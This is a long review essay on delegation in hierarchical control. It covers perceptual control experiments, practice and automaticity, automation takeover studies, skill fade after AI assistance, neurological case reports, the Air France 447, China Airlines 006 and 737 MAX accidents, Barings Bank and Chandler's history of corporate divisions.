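In healthy volunteers, timing rather than surgery can separate the levels, because a lower loop should start to correct a disturbance before a higher one has had time to change the lower loop's target. *The Hierarchical Behavior of Perception* (Marken, 1991) describes a demonstration that Powers and two colleagues published in 1960. A volunteer holds one arm straight out, and the experimenter gives the hand a brief push down as the signal to lower it as fast as possible. The arm first pushes up and only then goes down. Muscle recordings show that the upward push is an active response, and volunteers can't suppress it. The loop that holds the arm in place resists the experimenter's push as a disturbance until a slower process changes the loop's target.

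Marken and Powers tried a more exact version in 1989. People used a mouse to keep a cursor on a moving target, and the experimenters secretly reversed the mouse partway through, so that moving it right sent the cursor left. For about half a second, people kept correcting in the old way, which made the error grow faster and faster. If a person's corrections normally shrink a 10-millimetre error to 1.4 millimetres in half a second, the same corrections would enlarge it to 74 millimetres with the mouse reversed. People then adjusted and brought the cursor back, while the error of a model with only one loop kept growing until it went off the graph.

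A single loop with fixed settings can't recover from a change in which way the mouse works, but a single controller that slowly re-estimated the direction would. Whether to call the estimating part a higher level is partly a matter of taste. Marken concedes that finding a hierarchical description of behaviour doesn't prove that a hierarchical process produced it.

In 1986, Marken compared people with a hierarchical model. Each person moved two handles at once to keep the distances between two pairs of lines constant despite unpredictable disturbances. The model's behaviour typically correlated with the person's at about 0.99.

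Almost any good controller would score well on such a test. To keep a line still, the hand has to cancel whatever is pushing the line, so the disturbance largely determines how the hand moves. If one model cancels 95% of every push and another cancels 90%, their outputs rise and fall together almost perfectly, though the second leaves twice the error. In another paper by Marken, *Degrees of Freedom in Behavior*, people controlled a cursor in two dimensions, and independent feedback loops without a hierarchy also simulated them accurately. Accurate fits are therefore only weak evidence about how many levels people use, although they are good evidence that people control what they perceive.

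*Motor Control as the Control of Perception* (Marken, Mansell and Khatib, 2013) describes an experiment for which two theories make different predictions. Sixteen students watched shapes appear one after another around a circle. On different trials, they had to keep the shape a circle, keep the movement clockwise, or keep the sizes in the order small, medium, large. The computer occasionally changed each of these, and students pressed a mouse button to reverse changes to the one they were controlling. One theory attributes slow behaviour to the time needed to assemble complicated commands, so it predicts no difference between the three tasks, which all used the same button press. Perceptual control theory predicts that control will fail when the shapes appear too quickly for the person to perceive what they are controlling.

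Marken and colleagues analysed data from 14 students, after excluding two who had scored below chance on several trials. At 50 milliseconds per picture, the students controlled shape best, movement less well and sequence worst. Control of movement improved as the display slowed to 200 milliseconds per picture. Control of sequence improved significantly only when the display slowed from 200 to 450 milliseconds.

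A shape is visible in one picture and a movement takes two, so the display accounts for the advantage of shape. But two pictures are also enough to identify the sequence (medium follows small in one order, and large follows small in the other), so the extra difficulty of sequences must arise in the person.

The result supports a hierarchy of perception. It is less relevant to delegation, because in the researchers' model of the task all three loops act on the button directly and none sets a target for another. The rival explanation was also rather easy to reject, and a theorist who believes in central commands can still accept that people need time to recognise what they are looking at.

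### What consistent practice frees

The classic experiments on whether delegating a task to a lower level frees capacity at the higher level concern practice. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, summarise the first of these experiments and add several more. Before each trial, subjects memorised one to four characters, then tried to spot any of them in a rapid series of twenty displays, each with up to four characters. Under consistent practice, a target character never appeared as a distractor on any trial, whereas under varied practice it could be a distractor on the next trial.

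With four memorised characters and four on each display, subjects had 16 possible matches to check. As this number grew, they did much worse under varied practice but almost equally well under consistent practice. The hardest consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one.

The consistent targets in those experiments also belonged to a different category from the distractors, such as digits among letters, and adults already know these categories well. Shiffrin and Schneider therefore trained four new subjects with consonants only. The targets always came from nine letters in one half of the alphabet and the distractors from nine in the other half. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they found rose from just over 50% to about 90%. For roughly the first 600 trials they reported rehearsing the memorised letters with effort, and then they gradually stopped.

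After 2,100 trials, the experimenters swapped the two sets of letters and told the subjects so. Performance fell well below its level at the start of training. Subjects had originally needed about 900 trials, or three daily sessions, to find 90% of the targets. After the swap, they needed about 2,100, or seven sessions. They understood the new target, but the trained response kept drawing their attention to the old letters. Automatic responses save effort partly because they run without supervision, which also makes them slow to redirect.

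Insensitivity to load suggests that the search needs little attention, but it doesn't show what subjects could have done with the attention they saved. Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin come closer to answering this in their review *Automatic and Control Processing and Attention*, where they conclude that reduced capacity mainly harms tasks people perform under deliberate control. Later experimenters found the same insensitivity to the number of characters without extensive consistent practice, so something else in the original design may have contributed to it.

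### Reading while taking dictation

Spelke, Hirst and Neisser (1976), in *Skills of divided attention*, gave people a second task that needed real thought. Two students, Diane and John, read short stories silently while writing down unrelated words that an experimenter dictated, at about ten words a minute. They practised for an hour a day, five days a week. At first they read much more slowly than usual. After six weeks, a controlled test over six days gave these averages:

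| | Reading alone | Reading while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Diane, words per minute | 329 | 331 |
| John, words per minute | 491 | 477 |
| Diane, questions correct | 99% | 99% |
| John, questions correct | 96% | 86% |

John recalled 90% of the ideas in a passage with dictation and 88% without it, although his comprehension had looked worse with dictation in a less strict test some weeks earlier.

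The students had also stopped noticing what they were writing. The experimenters began to include runs of 20 related words, such as types of vehicle, or words that formed sentences. Diane and John wrote "trolley, skates, truck, horse, airplane" without realising that the words had anything in common, and later found it hard to believe that they had. They noticed only rhymes. People who took the same kinds of dictation without reading spotted the categories and sentences immediately.

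This looks like delegation with very sparse reports, in which a lower-level loop controls the writing and passes up almost nothing about meaning. But the reports changed with the instructions. When the experimenters told the students to look for related words, both detected nearly all the categories. Diane caught 42 of 69 sentences and John 41 of 55. Their reading slowed at first and then recovered.

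The researchers rejected the idea that the writing had become automatic. In a follow-up study, *Dividing Attention Without Alternation or Automaticity* (1980), Hirst, Spelke and colleagues trained two other people to copy whole sentences while reading. These subjects made fewer mistakes with real sentences than with random words, remembered the sentences better, and combined facts from successive sentences. They were extracting meaning from the sentences, not copying them mindlessly. The researchers concluded that attention is a skill and that practice can shift any limit on it.

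If so, the premise that a controller has limited attention, on which the argument for delegation mostly depends, applies more to untrained people than to trained ones. Training may not remove the limit entirely, though.

 

Dictation at ten words a minute leaves six seconds for each word. If Diane had looked away from the story for half a second each time, she would have lost about 28 words a minute, roughly as much as her speed varied from day to day. Hirst and colleagues tested whether people were switching attention between reading and dictation. They reasoned that readers can skip parts of a story more safely than parts of an encyclopedia article, because stories are more predictable. Three of the four people who had trained on stories took dictation just as well after moving to encyclopedia articles. This counts against one plausible way of switching, but the researchers admit that a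 critic can always propose faster switching.

The two studies are good evidence that practice lets a person do more at once, but neither shows whether a lower-level controller had taken over the writing or one well-trained process was doing both tasks.

### Bumps and bends

A mountain biker has to follow the trail and absorb bumps at the same time. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, studied this with a driving game. A winding trail scrolls down a screen, and the player keeps a cursor on it with a steering wheel while a motor jerks the wheel to imitate bumps. Players can see the bends coming but not the bumps. They face bumps alone, bends alone, and then both. *WheelCon* (2018) describes the gaming platform and a version of the test in which each condition lasts 60 seconds and the combined run repeats the same bumps and bends,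 with one second's warning of each bend.

If handling bumps used up capacity that players needed for the bends, error in the combined run should exceed the sum of the errors in the two separate runs. Nakahira and colleagues found no significant difference between the combined error and the sum, and the two correlated at 0.57. They concluded that researchers can analyse the reflex layer and the planning layer separately.

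The evidence for this is moderate at best. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. More importantly, errors can add up without any layers. A single controller that leaves a tenth of every disturbance uncorrected would leave an error of 1 after a bump of 10 units, 2 after a bend of 20, and 3 after both together. The result does suggest that the two jobs didn't interfere much, which delegation requires, but it can't show that two controllers shared them. The theory behind the experiment also assumes that bumps and bends are independent and small, so it doesn't cover a bump that throws the rider off the trail, which the planner would have to handle.

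The same paper suggests a demonstration that separates two layers more clearly. If you hold your head still and move a hand from side to side in front of your eyes, the hand starts to blur at one or two swings a second. If you keep the hand still and shake your head instead, the hand stays sharp at much higher speeds. Following the hand depends on a visual loop with a delay of about 100 milliseconds, while a reflex driven by the inner ear compensates for head movements in about 10. The reflex measures only the head's movement, so it gets no feedback on whether its compensation worked. The cerebellum adjusts the reflex's strength over time, for example when new glasses change how far the image shifts. This is closer to delegation than anything in the driving game, because a slower process adjusts how a faster one responds.

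### When attention goes back to the steps

If a skilled movement runs well without attention, attending to it might make it worse. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr tested this with golf putting in *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001). Expert golfers could say more than novices about how to putt in general but remembered less about the putts they had just made, as one would expect if they hadn't been attending to each step.

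Beilock and Carr then trained people to putt and tested them under pressure to do well. Their putting got worse, except in a group that had practised in front of a video camera and was therefore used to feeling self-conscious. Practising with a distracting second task did not protect people from this decline. Pressure did not harm performance on a kind of mental arithmetic that people still worked through step by step.

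*Attention*, a textbook chapter, cites this work for the claim that paying attention to an automated skill can make it break down. The experiments support that claim indirectly, since they manipulated pressure and left attention to be inferred. Beilock, Carr and two colleagues ran a more direct test in 2002. Experienced golfers putted better while listening for a particular sound than while monitoring their own swing. Experienced footballers showed the same pattern when dribbling with their stronger foot, but did better with their weaker foot when they paid attention to it.

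A higher level can reduce performance by intervening when nothing is wrong, but the same intervention helps when the lower level hasn't mastered the skill. A supervisor who can't tell these situations apart may do harm by intervening or by holding back.

### Taking over from a machine

When a lower-level controller fails, someone may have to do its job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about people who supervise automatic plants and aircraft. Designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate and the job of watching the machine and taking over if it fails. Bainbridge argued that automating the routine work makes these remaining tasks harder.

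Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again at the controls. Someone who takes over in an emergency also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators in manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but in an emergency there is no time to do this. Emergencies are also unusual by definition, so they demand more skill than ordinary operation.

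People also cannot be relied on to notice the failure, because even motivated observers lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. A good automatic controller also hides the early signs. Suppose a pipe slowly clogs, and a flow controller compensates by opening its valve one percentage point further each day, starting from half open. An operator who watches the flow sees a steady reading for 50 days. Then the valve is fully open, the flow starts to fall, and the operator has to deal with a badly clogged pipe. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

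Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer program, from none to full automation. When the program failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide by themselves than people who had been working manually, and they had understood the situation less well. These effects were smaller for people who had kept some part in the decisions. The experiment was too short for fading skill to explain much of this. Endsley and Kiris attributed the effects mainly to the change from actively working out what to do to passively watching.

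In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. More automation improved routine performance, but it worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance when the automation failed. The losses were clearest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. This is a drawback for delegation, which involves handing over the choice of actions.

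The trade-off may not be universal. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that they had not found it among licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator. Professional operators have years of training and work in teams on displays designed for them, so results from volunteers doing simplified tasks may overstate the problem for professionals. But a simulator study with few crews can easily miss a real effect.

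### Which skills fade

Stephen Casner and colleagues examined Bainbridge's claim about fading skill in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though they said they seldom practised either. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

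The pilots could still do what the lower loops did, but they were weaker at skills that a supervisor also needs. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots keep these skills better if they stay mentally involved while the automation is flying. But the study had only 16 pilots and no measurements from before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared four Polish endoscopy centres before and after they introduced an AI system that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. It included only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before and 145 of 648 after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points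 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If AI caused this drop, three months were enough to make experienced doctors miss adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17. But the study is observational, with no random assignment of doctors to AI and no comparison group that worked without it throughout. The patients or the workload may have changed over the same months, and once doctors had AI, they may have chosen different patients to examine without it.

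In a randomised experiment reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed to give hints, or without AI. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hint version scored 127% higher. In an exam without AI, the ordinary-chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI, while the hint group scored about the same.

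The way a delegate helps therefore seems to matter as much as how well it performs. But the students were learning the mathematics for the first time, so the experiment measured skills they failed to acquire, whereas the doctors already had theirs. To test whether established skills fade, a hospital could randomly assign experienced endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then compare the two groups' detection rates when both work without it.

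## Case reports: what happened when lower-level controllers failed

Illness occasionally takes away a person's sense of limb position, which lets researchers study how much depends on it in a way no experimenter could arrange. The best-known case is Ian Waterman, a British man who lost this sense at 19 after a viral infection. The neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole has studied him for decades, and scientific papers refer to Waterman as IW.

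### Moving by sight

The illness destroyed the nerve fibres that carry information about movement, position, pressure and light touch from everywhere below Waterman's neck. He still feels pain and temperature, and the nerves to his muscles work normally, so his muscles contract on command. But according to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, he couldn't make any controlled movement at first. His brain received no signal showing where a limb had moved, like a control loop that has lost its sensor but kept its controller and actuator. He also has no stretch reflexes, so his spinal cord no longer makes his muscles resist when something pushes his outstretched arm.

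*Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* describes how Waterman taught himself to move again over several years by watching his limbs and thinking about each action. In Cole's accounts, he learned to sit, stand, walk, dress, write and drive, and he held a job. He used a slow loop of vision and deliberate thought to do work that fast loops do in other people.

Waterman, the subject of Cole's book *Pride and a Daily Marathon*, has to think about every movement, and even about staying upright in a chair. A head cold is enough to send him to bed, because he can't concentrate well enough to move.

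In the dark he also loses his sight, which he uses as a substitute sensor. Cole describes him falling to the floor when the lights went out unexpectedly. *The importance of visual control and biomechanics* explains that he can't directly perceive the position of his trunk or limbs without seeing his body. His attempts to handle objects almost completely break down when he can't see, although the gestures he makes while talking stay largely in time with his speech. He can also make larger or smaller wrist movements on request without seeing his hand. He can therefore still send some suitable commands without feedback, but he can't correct them when something unexpected happens.

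Waterman says he plans movements by imagining them. *The Effect of Chronic Deafferentation on Mental Imagery* (ter Horst, Cole and colleagues, 2012) tested this with a task in which he mentally rotated images. He was worse than healthy people at imagining movement from the inside, but better at visual imagery. He probably plans mostly by picturing how a movement should look.

Waterman lost a large share of the lower-level controllers he grew up with and still regained an independent life. His recovery is evidence against the strongest form of the dependence claim, that an agent's wider abilities must collapse after such a loss. It supports the weaker claim that a higher level can take over but has less capacity left for its other work. The case doesn't show that anyone could manage without lower-level control altogether, because Waterman kept his inner-ear sense of balance and the loops that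 regulate breathing and blood pressure.

A woman known as GL has a similar condition, but her loss extends up to the mouth and includes the neck muscles. *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* reports that she never walked unaided again and gave up trying because it was so demanding. That may have been a sensible use of limited attention. Doctors know of only a few such people worldwide, too few to tell whether Waterman's recovery or GL's decision is more typical.

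### Losing automatic walking

Parkinson's disease is a much more common example of a similar loss. In 2010, Peter Redgrave and colleagues proposed that many of its symptoms come from a failure of habitual control. The disease kills cells that supply dopamine, a chemical messenger, to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Hernández, Redgrave and Obeso (2015), in *Habitual behavior and dopamine cell vulnerability in Parkinson disease*, explain that the first cells to die mainly supply a region associated with habits. This would account for early trouble with automatic movements such as walking and writing.

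On this account, patients have to rely on deliberate, goal-directed control for actions that used to run by habit. Redgrave and colleagues suggested that the damaged habit circuits also send distorted signals that obstruct deliberate movements. If so, a patient has a harder problem than someone whose lower-level controller has merely stopped, because the higher level has to overcome those signals while also doing the lower level's job.

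Patients often move better when a doctor is examining them than at home. *Prosody matters* explains this with the same theory, and adds that freezing, in which a person tries to walk but can't step effectively, is less common in research settings than in everyday life. Patients probably pay more attention to walking in a clinic, so a researcher who tests them only there may underestimate how much automatic control they have lost.

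Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report problems with both goal-directed and habitual control in *Impaired Formation and Expression of Goal-Directed and Habitual Control in Parkinson's Disease*, so the division between lost habits and preserved goals is too neat. *Sensory Attenuation in Sport and Rehabilitation* also points out that goal-directed movement need not be conscious in every detail. For example, someone can intend to walk upstairs without deciding how to move each leg.

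Walking also takes more attention as people age. In 1997, Lillemor Lundin-Olsson and two colleagues described a simple test for this. They walked with each of 58 residents of sheltered housing, started a conversation on the way, and noted who stopped walking to talk. Twelve people stopped, and 10 of them (83%) fell within the next six months, compared with 11 of the 46 who kept walking (24%).

Stopping was therefore a strong warning sign, but the test missed 11 of the 21 people who fell. It also doesn't show that talking caused the falls. Someone who stops to answer a question may be protecting herself by walking only when she can give it her full attention, and weak muscles or poor balance could explain both the stopping and the falls. The sign is less common in fitter groups. In *Functional reserve mitigates cognitive-motor dual-task costs in older adults*, only 123 of the 3,882 older people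 with a recorded answer (3%) stopped walking when talking.

### Air France 447

Accident investigators can often reconstruct second by second what a machine did and what its crew could have known. But they choose their cases because something went badly wrong. An accident shows that a particular fault can lead to disaster. To estimate how often it does, investigators would also need to count the times the same fault occurred without serious consequences.

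Before it crashed on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. An alarm sounded and a light came on, according to the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA. The crew had no notice beforehand and no explanation. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no message on the pilots' display clearly indicated this.

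The same fault switched off the automatic protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. One co-pilot took over and pulled the nose up sharply while trying to stop the plane from rolling. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague identified the main symptom, saying that they had lost the airspeed readings, but the crew never applied the procedure for that problem.

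The crew could still have recovered easily by holding a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings returned. The speed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds. In the BEA's simulation, the plane's height and nose angle would have changed little if the pilot had made no inputs, although the plane would have gradually rolled to one side. The actual plane climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed.

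At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The crew now needed to lower the nose promptly, but the pilot kept raising it. Some of his instrument readings supported this. The flight director, the part of the lower-level controller that shows a pilot what nose angle to fly, had disappeared and then returned with a new but wrong reference value, a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks he may have followed it because he believed it would keep him at cruising height.

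The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The plane was near its original height but falling at 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning had just stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the readings on which the warning depended. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to make things worse. The BEA concluded that by 2:12 only an extremely determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The plane hit the sea two and a half minutes later, and all 228 people on board died.

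The BEA also studied 13 similar losses of airspeed readings on other A330s and A340s. The autopilot disconnected every time, and none of the recordings or crew accounts showed pilots applying the airspeed procedure, yet every plane stayed within its safe limits. In these cases, an unexplained handover did not by itself cause a crash. They don't give a reliable crash rate, because the BEA could study only flights for which it had data. The sample is also small. If one such failure in five ended in a crash, a random sample of 13 would still have about a 5% chance of including no crashes.

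In the takeover experiments, people who had been watching a machine were slow to understand a problem it handed back to them. These pilots also faced turbulence and conflicting alarms, and had never practised flying by hand at high altitude.

### China Airlines 006

The autopilot of China Airlines flight 006 stayed on too long. On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when the outer engine on its right wing failed to speed up with the other three. *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1986) describes what followed.

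The plane had more thrust on the left than on the right, so it tended to turn and roll right. The autopilot held the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel to the left. The autopilot could move the control surfaces on the wings but not the rudder, which counters a lost engine more effectively. As the plane slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further to get the same effect.

| Time | Control wheel | Wings |
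|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at or near the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

The captain knew about the engine within a couple of minutes and could see that the plane was losing speed, but the wings looked almost normal until the autopilot was already saturated. The wheel's movement was the clearest early sign, but pilots don't normally check the wheel when they scan their instruments, and the captain didn't have his hands on it.

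The pilot's training manual told him to apply rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. He could have used this simple remedy at any time in the two and a half minutes between the start of the engine trouble and the autopilot reaching its limit, and for some time after that, before the bank became steep. But he was concentrating on the airspeed, and he disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 only to lower the nose faster. By then the plane had been rolling uncorrected for about a minute.

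The plane rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, where the captain could no longer tell which way up it was. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, after coming out of the cloud and seeing the horizon. The dive tore off parts of the tail and seriously injured two people, but all 274 on board survived.

The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The captain should have checked the plane's attitude, but a gauge showing how much of its range the autopilot had left would have made the problem much harder to miss. Engineers can design a cascade so that the inner controller signals when it reaches its limit, but the captain had no equivalent signal.

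The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights that month. Both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued safely, so the engine fault alone didn't make the dive inevitable.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a lower-level controller called MCAS worked as programmed, but on a false sensor reading. MCAS lowered the nose when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed dangerously steep, by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail. It operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and it relied on one angle sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

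Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left-hand angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) found that this sensor was the only source of data for MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, and that nobody had told the pilots MCAS existed (*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia*, 2019).

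The pilots knew something was wrong as soon as they took off, because the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall and their speed and altitude readings disagreed. After they retracted the flaps, the nose also dropped repeatedly. They didn't know that one angle sensor was faulty, because the alert for a disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on this plane.

Each time MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain raised it with a switch on his control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times before he handed the controls to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The plane soon went into a dive they couldn't recover from, and all 189 people on board died.

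The captain was correcting for the false reading, as the outer loop of a cascade does. But he had to repeat the correction every few seconds while dealing with alarms from the same faulty sensor. The plane remained controllable as long as he kept correcting. He could also have ended the problem with two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser.

On the plane's previous flight, the day before, the pilots had the same faulty sensor. They turned off those switches and flew on to Jakarta with the captain's column still shaking, helped by an extra pilot travelling in the cockpit. But the captain reported only part of the problem in the maintenance log, leaving out the column shaking and the use of the switches, so the next crew didn't learn what had worked.

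Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines about the switches before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, so its pilots had knowledge that the Lion Air crew lacked. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report Ethiopian Airlines Group B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2019) shows that they had little time to use it. Soon after take-off, the left-hand sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees while the right-hand one's stayed near 15.

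At 5:40:00, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, where a lower setting pushes the nose further down. The captain brought it back only to 2.4. MCAS then moved it to 0.4, and the pilots brought it back to 2.3. At 5:40:35, the first officer called for the cutoff switches, and the next automatic command had no effect.

The crew had correctly stopped MCAS within about 40 seconds, but the stabiliser was still well below its original setting. The switches had also cut off the pilots' own electric control of the stabiliser, so they could move it only by turning a wheel by hand. This is very hard at high speed, and the engines were still at take-off thrust. The first officer reported that the manual method wasn't working.

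More than two minutes later, the recorder shows two brief electric movements of the stabiliser, so someone had apparently turned the power back on. About five seconds after that, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the plane crashed less than a minute later, killing all 157 people on board. The crew would have had a better chance if they had reduced thrust earlier or raised the stabiliser fully before using the cutoff switches. Knowing how to disconnect a lower-level controller isn't always enough, because the operator may still have to undo what it has already done.

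Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. The NTSB (2023) criticised the final Ethiopian report for paying too little attention to human performance. That criticism doesn't rule out a serious design fault, because a system that depends on one sensor and needs a quick, well-judged response from its operators can fail in both the automation and the operators' response.

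### Barings Bank

At Barings, a London merchant bank, the lower-level controller was Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore who was supposedly making small, low-risk profits from price differences between the exchanges there and in Japan. He had a reason to hide his results, and he also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) found that he had hidden unauthorised trades in account 88888, which he opened in 1992.

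The hidden losses came to £2 million at the end of that year, £23 million at the end of 1993 and £208 million at the end of 1994. For 1994, the bank's books showed his managers a profit of £28.5 million for his office, when it had really lost £185 million. Under Taylor's exception principle, results that good should have attracted attention anyway.

Managers in London did receive evidence that something was wrong. In August 1994, an internal audit warned that Leeson had too much power because he controlled both the trading and the records. He also needed more and more cash for margin payments, the deposits that exchanges require from traders with open contracts. According to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, the group's securities company received details of those payments every day. This information could have helped expose the concealed losses.

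In late November or early December 1994, two senior managers, Ron Baker and Mary Walz, raised concerns that the answers they were getting about the Singapore accounts weren't detailed enough. According to The Independent, a colleague's review then satisfied them about the cost of funding, but another manager objected that nobody had reconciled the client accounts. Barings assigned the reconciliation to Simon Jones, an operations director in the region, and to Leeson himself.

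That decision wasted what was probably the best remaining chance to find account 88888, which someone independent could have done by comparing the bank's records with the exchange's. The loss was then at most around £208 million, which would have been very serious for Barings but was only a quarter of what it became. The managers had weeks to check, whereas the pilots had seconds or minutes.

Leeson's managers kept sending money. He bet heavily that Japanese share prices would rise, and increased his bets when prices fell after the Kobe earthquake in January 1995. The managers found out in the last days of February, after he had left Singapore, when the losses were approaching £827 million.

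Leeson's deceit only partly explains why his trading went undetected for so long. Hansard (1995) records Lord Eatwell telling the House of Lords in July 1995 that the inquiry's main findings included "a total management failure" as well as the concealed trading. A manager who delegates trading can't rely on the trader's own records to check it, just as pilots can't check a sensor against an alarm that the same sensor controls.

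By the last weekend, Barings could do very little. The Bank of England gathered leading bankers, who agreed to recapitalise Barings. The Independent's *Bank fails to rescue Barings* reported that the plan failed because nobody could put a limit on further losses from Leeson's open contracts. Closing them eventually raised the total loss to £927 million, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*.

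## Field studies of organisations that delegate

Most organisations delegate every day without a disaster like the one at Barings. Researchers can use prices, sales or finished projects to check fairly easily whether the delegated work improves. The widening claim, that delegation lets the people at the top take on broader problems, is harder to check, and few field studies have tried.

### Du Pont and General Motors

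In *Strategy and Structure* (1962), the business historian Alfred Chandler traced how four American companies reorganised: Du Pont, General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Sears, Roebuck. An article in *American Heritage* describes their earlier structures as either too loose or too rigid.

Du Pont's structure was too rigid. The company had long made explosives and had recently expanded into products such as paint, but one department still made everything and another sold it. Selling explosives to mines is very different from selling paint to households. Nobody below the top executives was responsible for paint as a business, so any dispute between the people who made it and the people who sold it could reach those executives.

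*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) recounts an argument at Du Pont over whether to decentralise. In early 1920, a committee of young managers proposed a separate division for each product line. Senior managers objected that the company would lose the efficiency each department had built up, and wanted to give headquarters better information instead. Then a recession brought losses on every product except explosives. One executive called for a "dictator", while another thought the separate businesses would adapt better by themselves. In September 1921, Du Pont gave the head of each product department full authority over his business, subject only to the executive committee.

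The members of that committee no longer ran departments. They judged the divisions' results, decided which divisions should get new capital and planned for the company as a whole. In a passage quoted in London Business School's *Strategy and structure redux*, Chandler says the structure's chief advantage was that it took the people responsible for the whole enterprise away from routine work.

Head office still needed a way to compare paint with explosives. Du Pont used return on investment, which its finance executive Donaldson Brown had split into two parts:

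*profit / capital = (profit / sales) × (sales / capital)*.

Suppose the paint division makes a profit of 6 on annual sales of 100 and uses capital of 75. Its profit margin is 6%, its sales are 1.33 times its capital, and its return on capital is 8%. If it held less unsold stock and needed capital of only 50, the same margin would give a return of 12%. An executive who sees the margin and the ratio of sales to capital separately can tell that the problem is idle stock rather than low prices, and can set the division a target without deciding which colours to make.

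General Motors had the opposite problem. Its founder, Billy Durant, had bought one car company after another and largely left them alone. Without reports or limits, his head office couldn't direct the company, and when demand collapsed in 1920, the divisions were holding large stocks of materials for cars they couldn't sell. Alfred Sloan, who led the reorganisation, let the divisions go on running themselves but took back some control. He gave head office control of capital and better information about results, which allowed it to direct more of the company. By the mid-1920s, dealers were reporting their sales every ten days.

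Chandler's histories are directly relevant to the widening claim because they describe what executives did with their time. They are weaker evidence that the new structure caused the companies' later success. Chandler chose four large companies that had survived, and he had no measure of how executives' working hours changed. The recession was also over by the time Du Pont reorganised, so its sales would probably have recovered somewhat anyway.

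### Do firms with divisions earn more?

Williamson, who had argued that lost instructions limit the size of firms, later generalised from Chandler's history. He predicted that large firms with self-running divisions would pursue profit more consistently, and at lower cost, than large firms organised by function.

Armour and Teece (1978), in *Organizational Structure and Economic Performance*, tested whether the multidivisional structure made petroleum firms more profitable, using data from 1955 to 1973. While the structure was spreading through the industry, firms that had it were more profitable than firms that didn't. Once it had spread, the difference disappeared.

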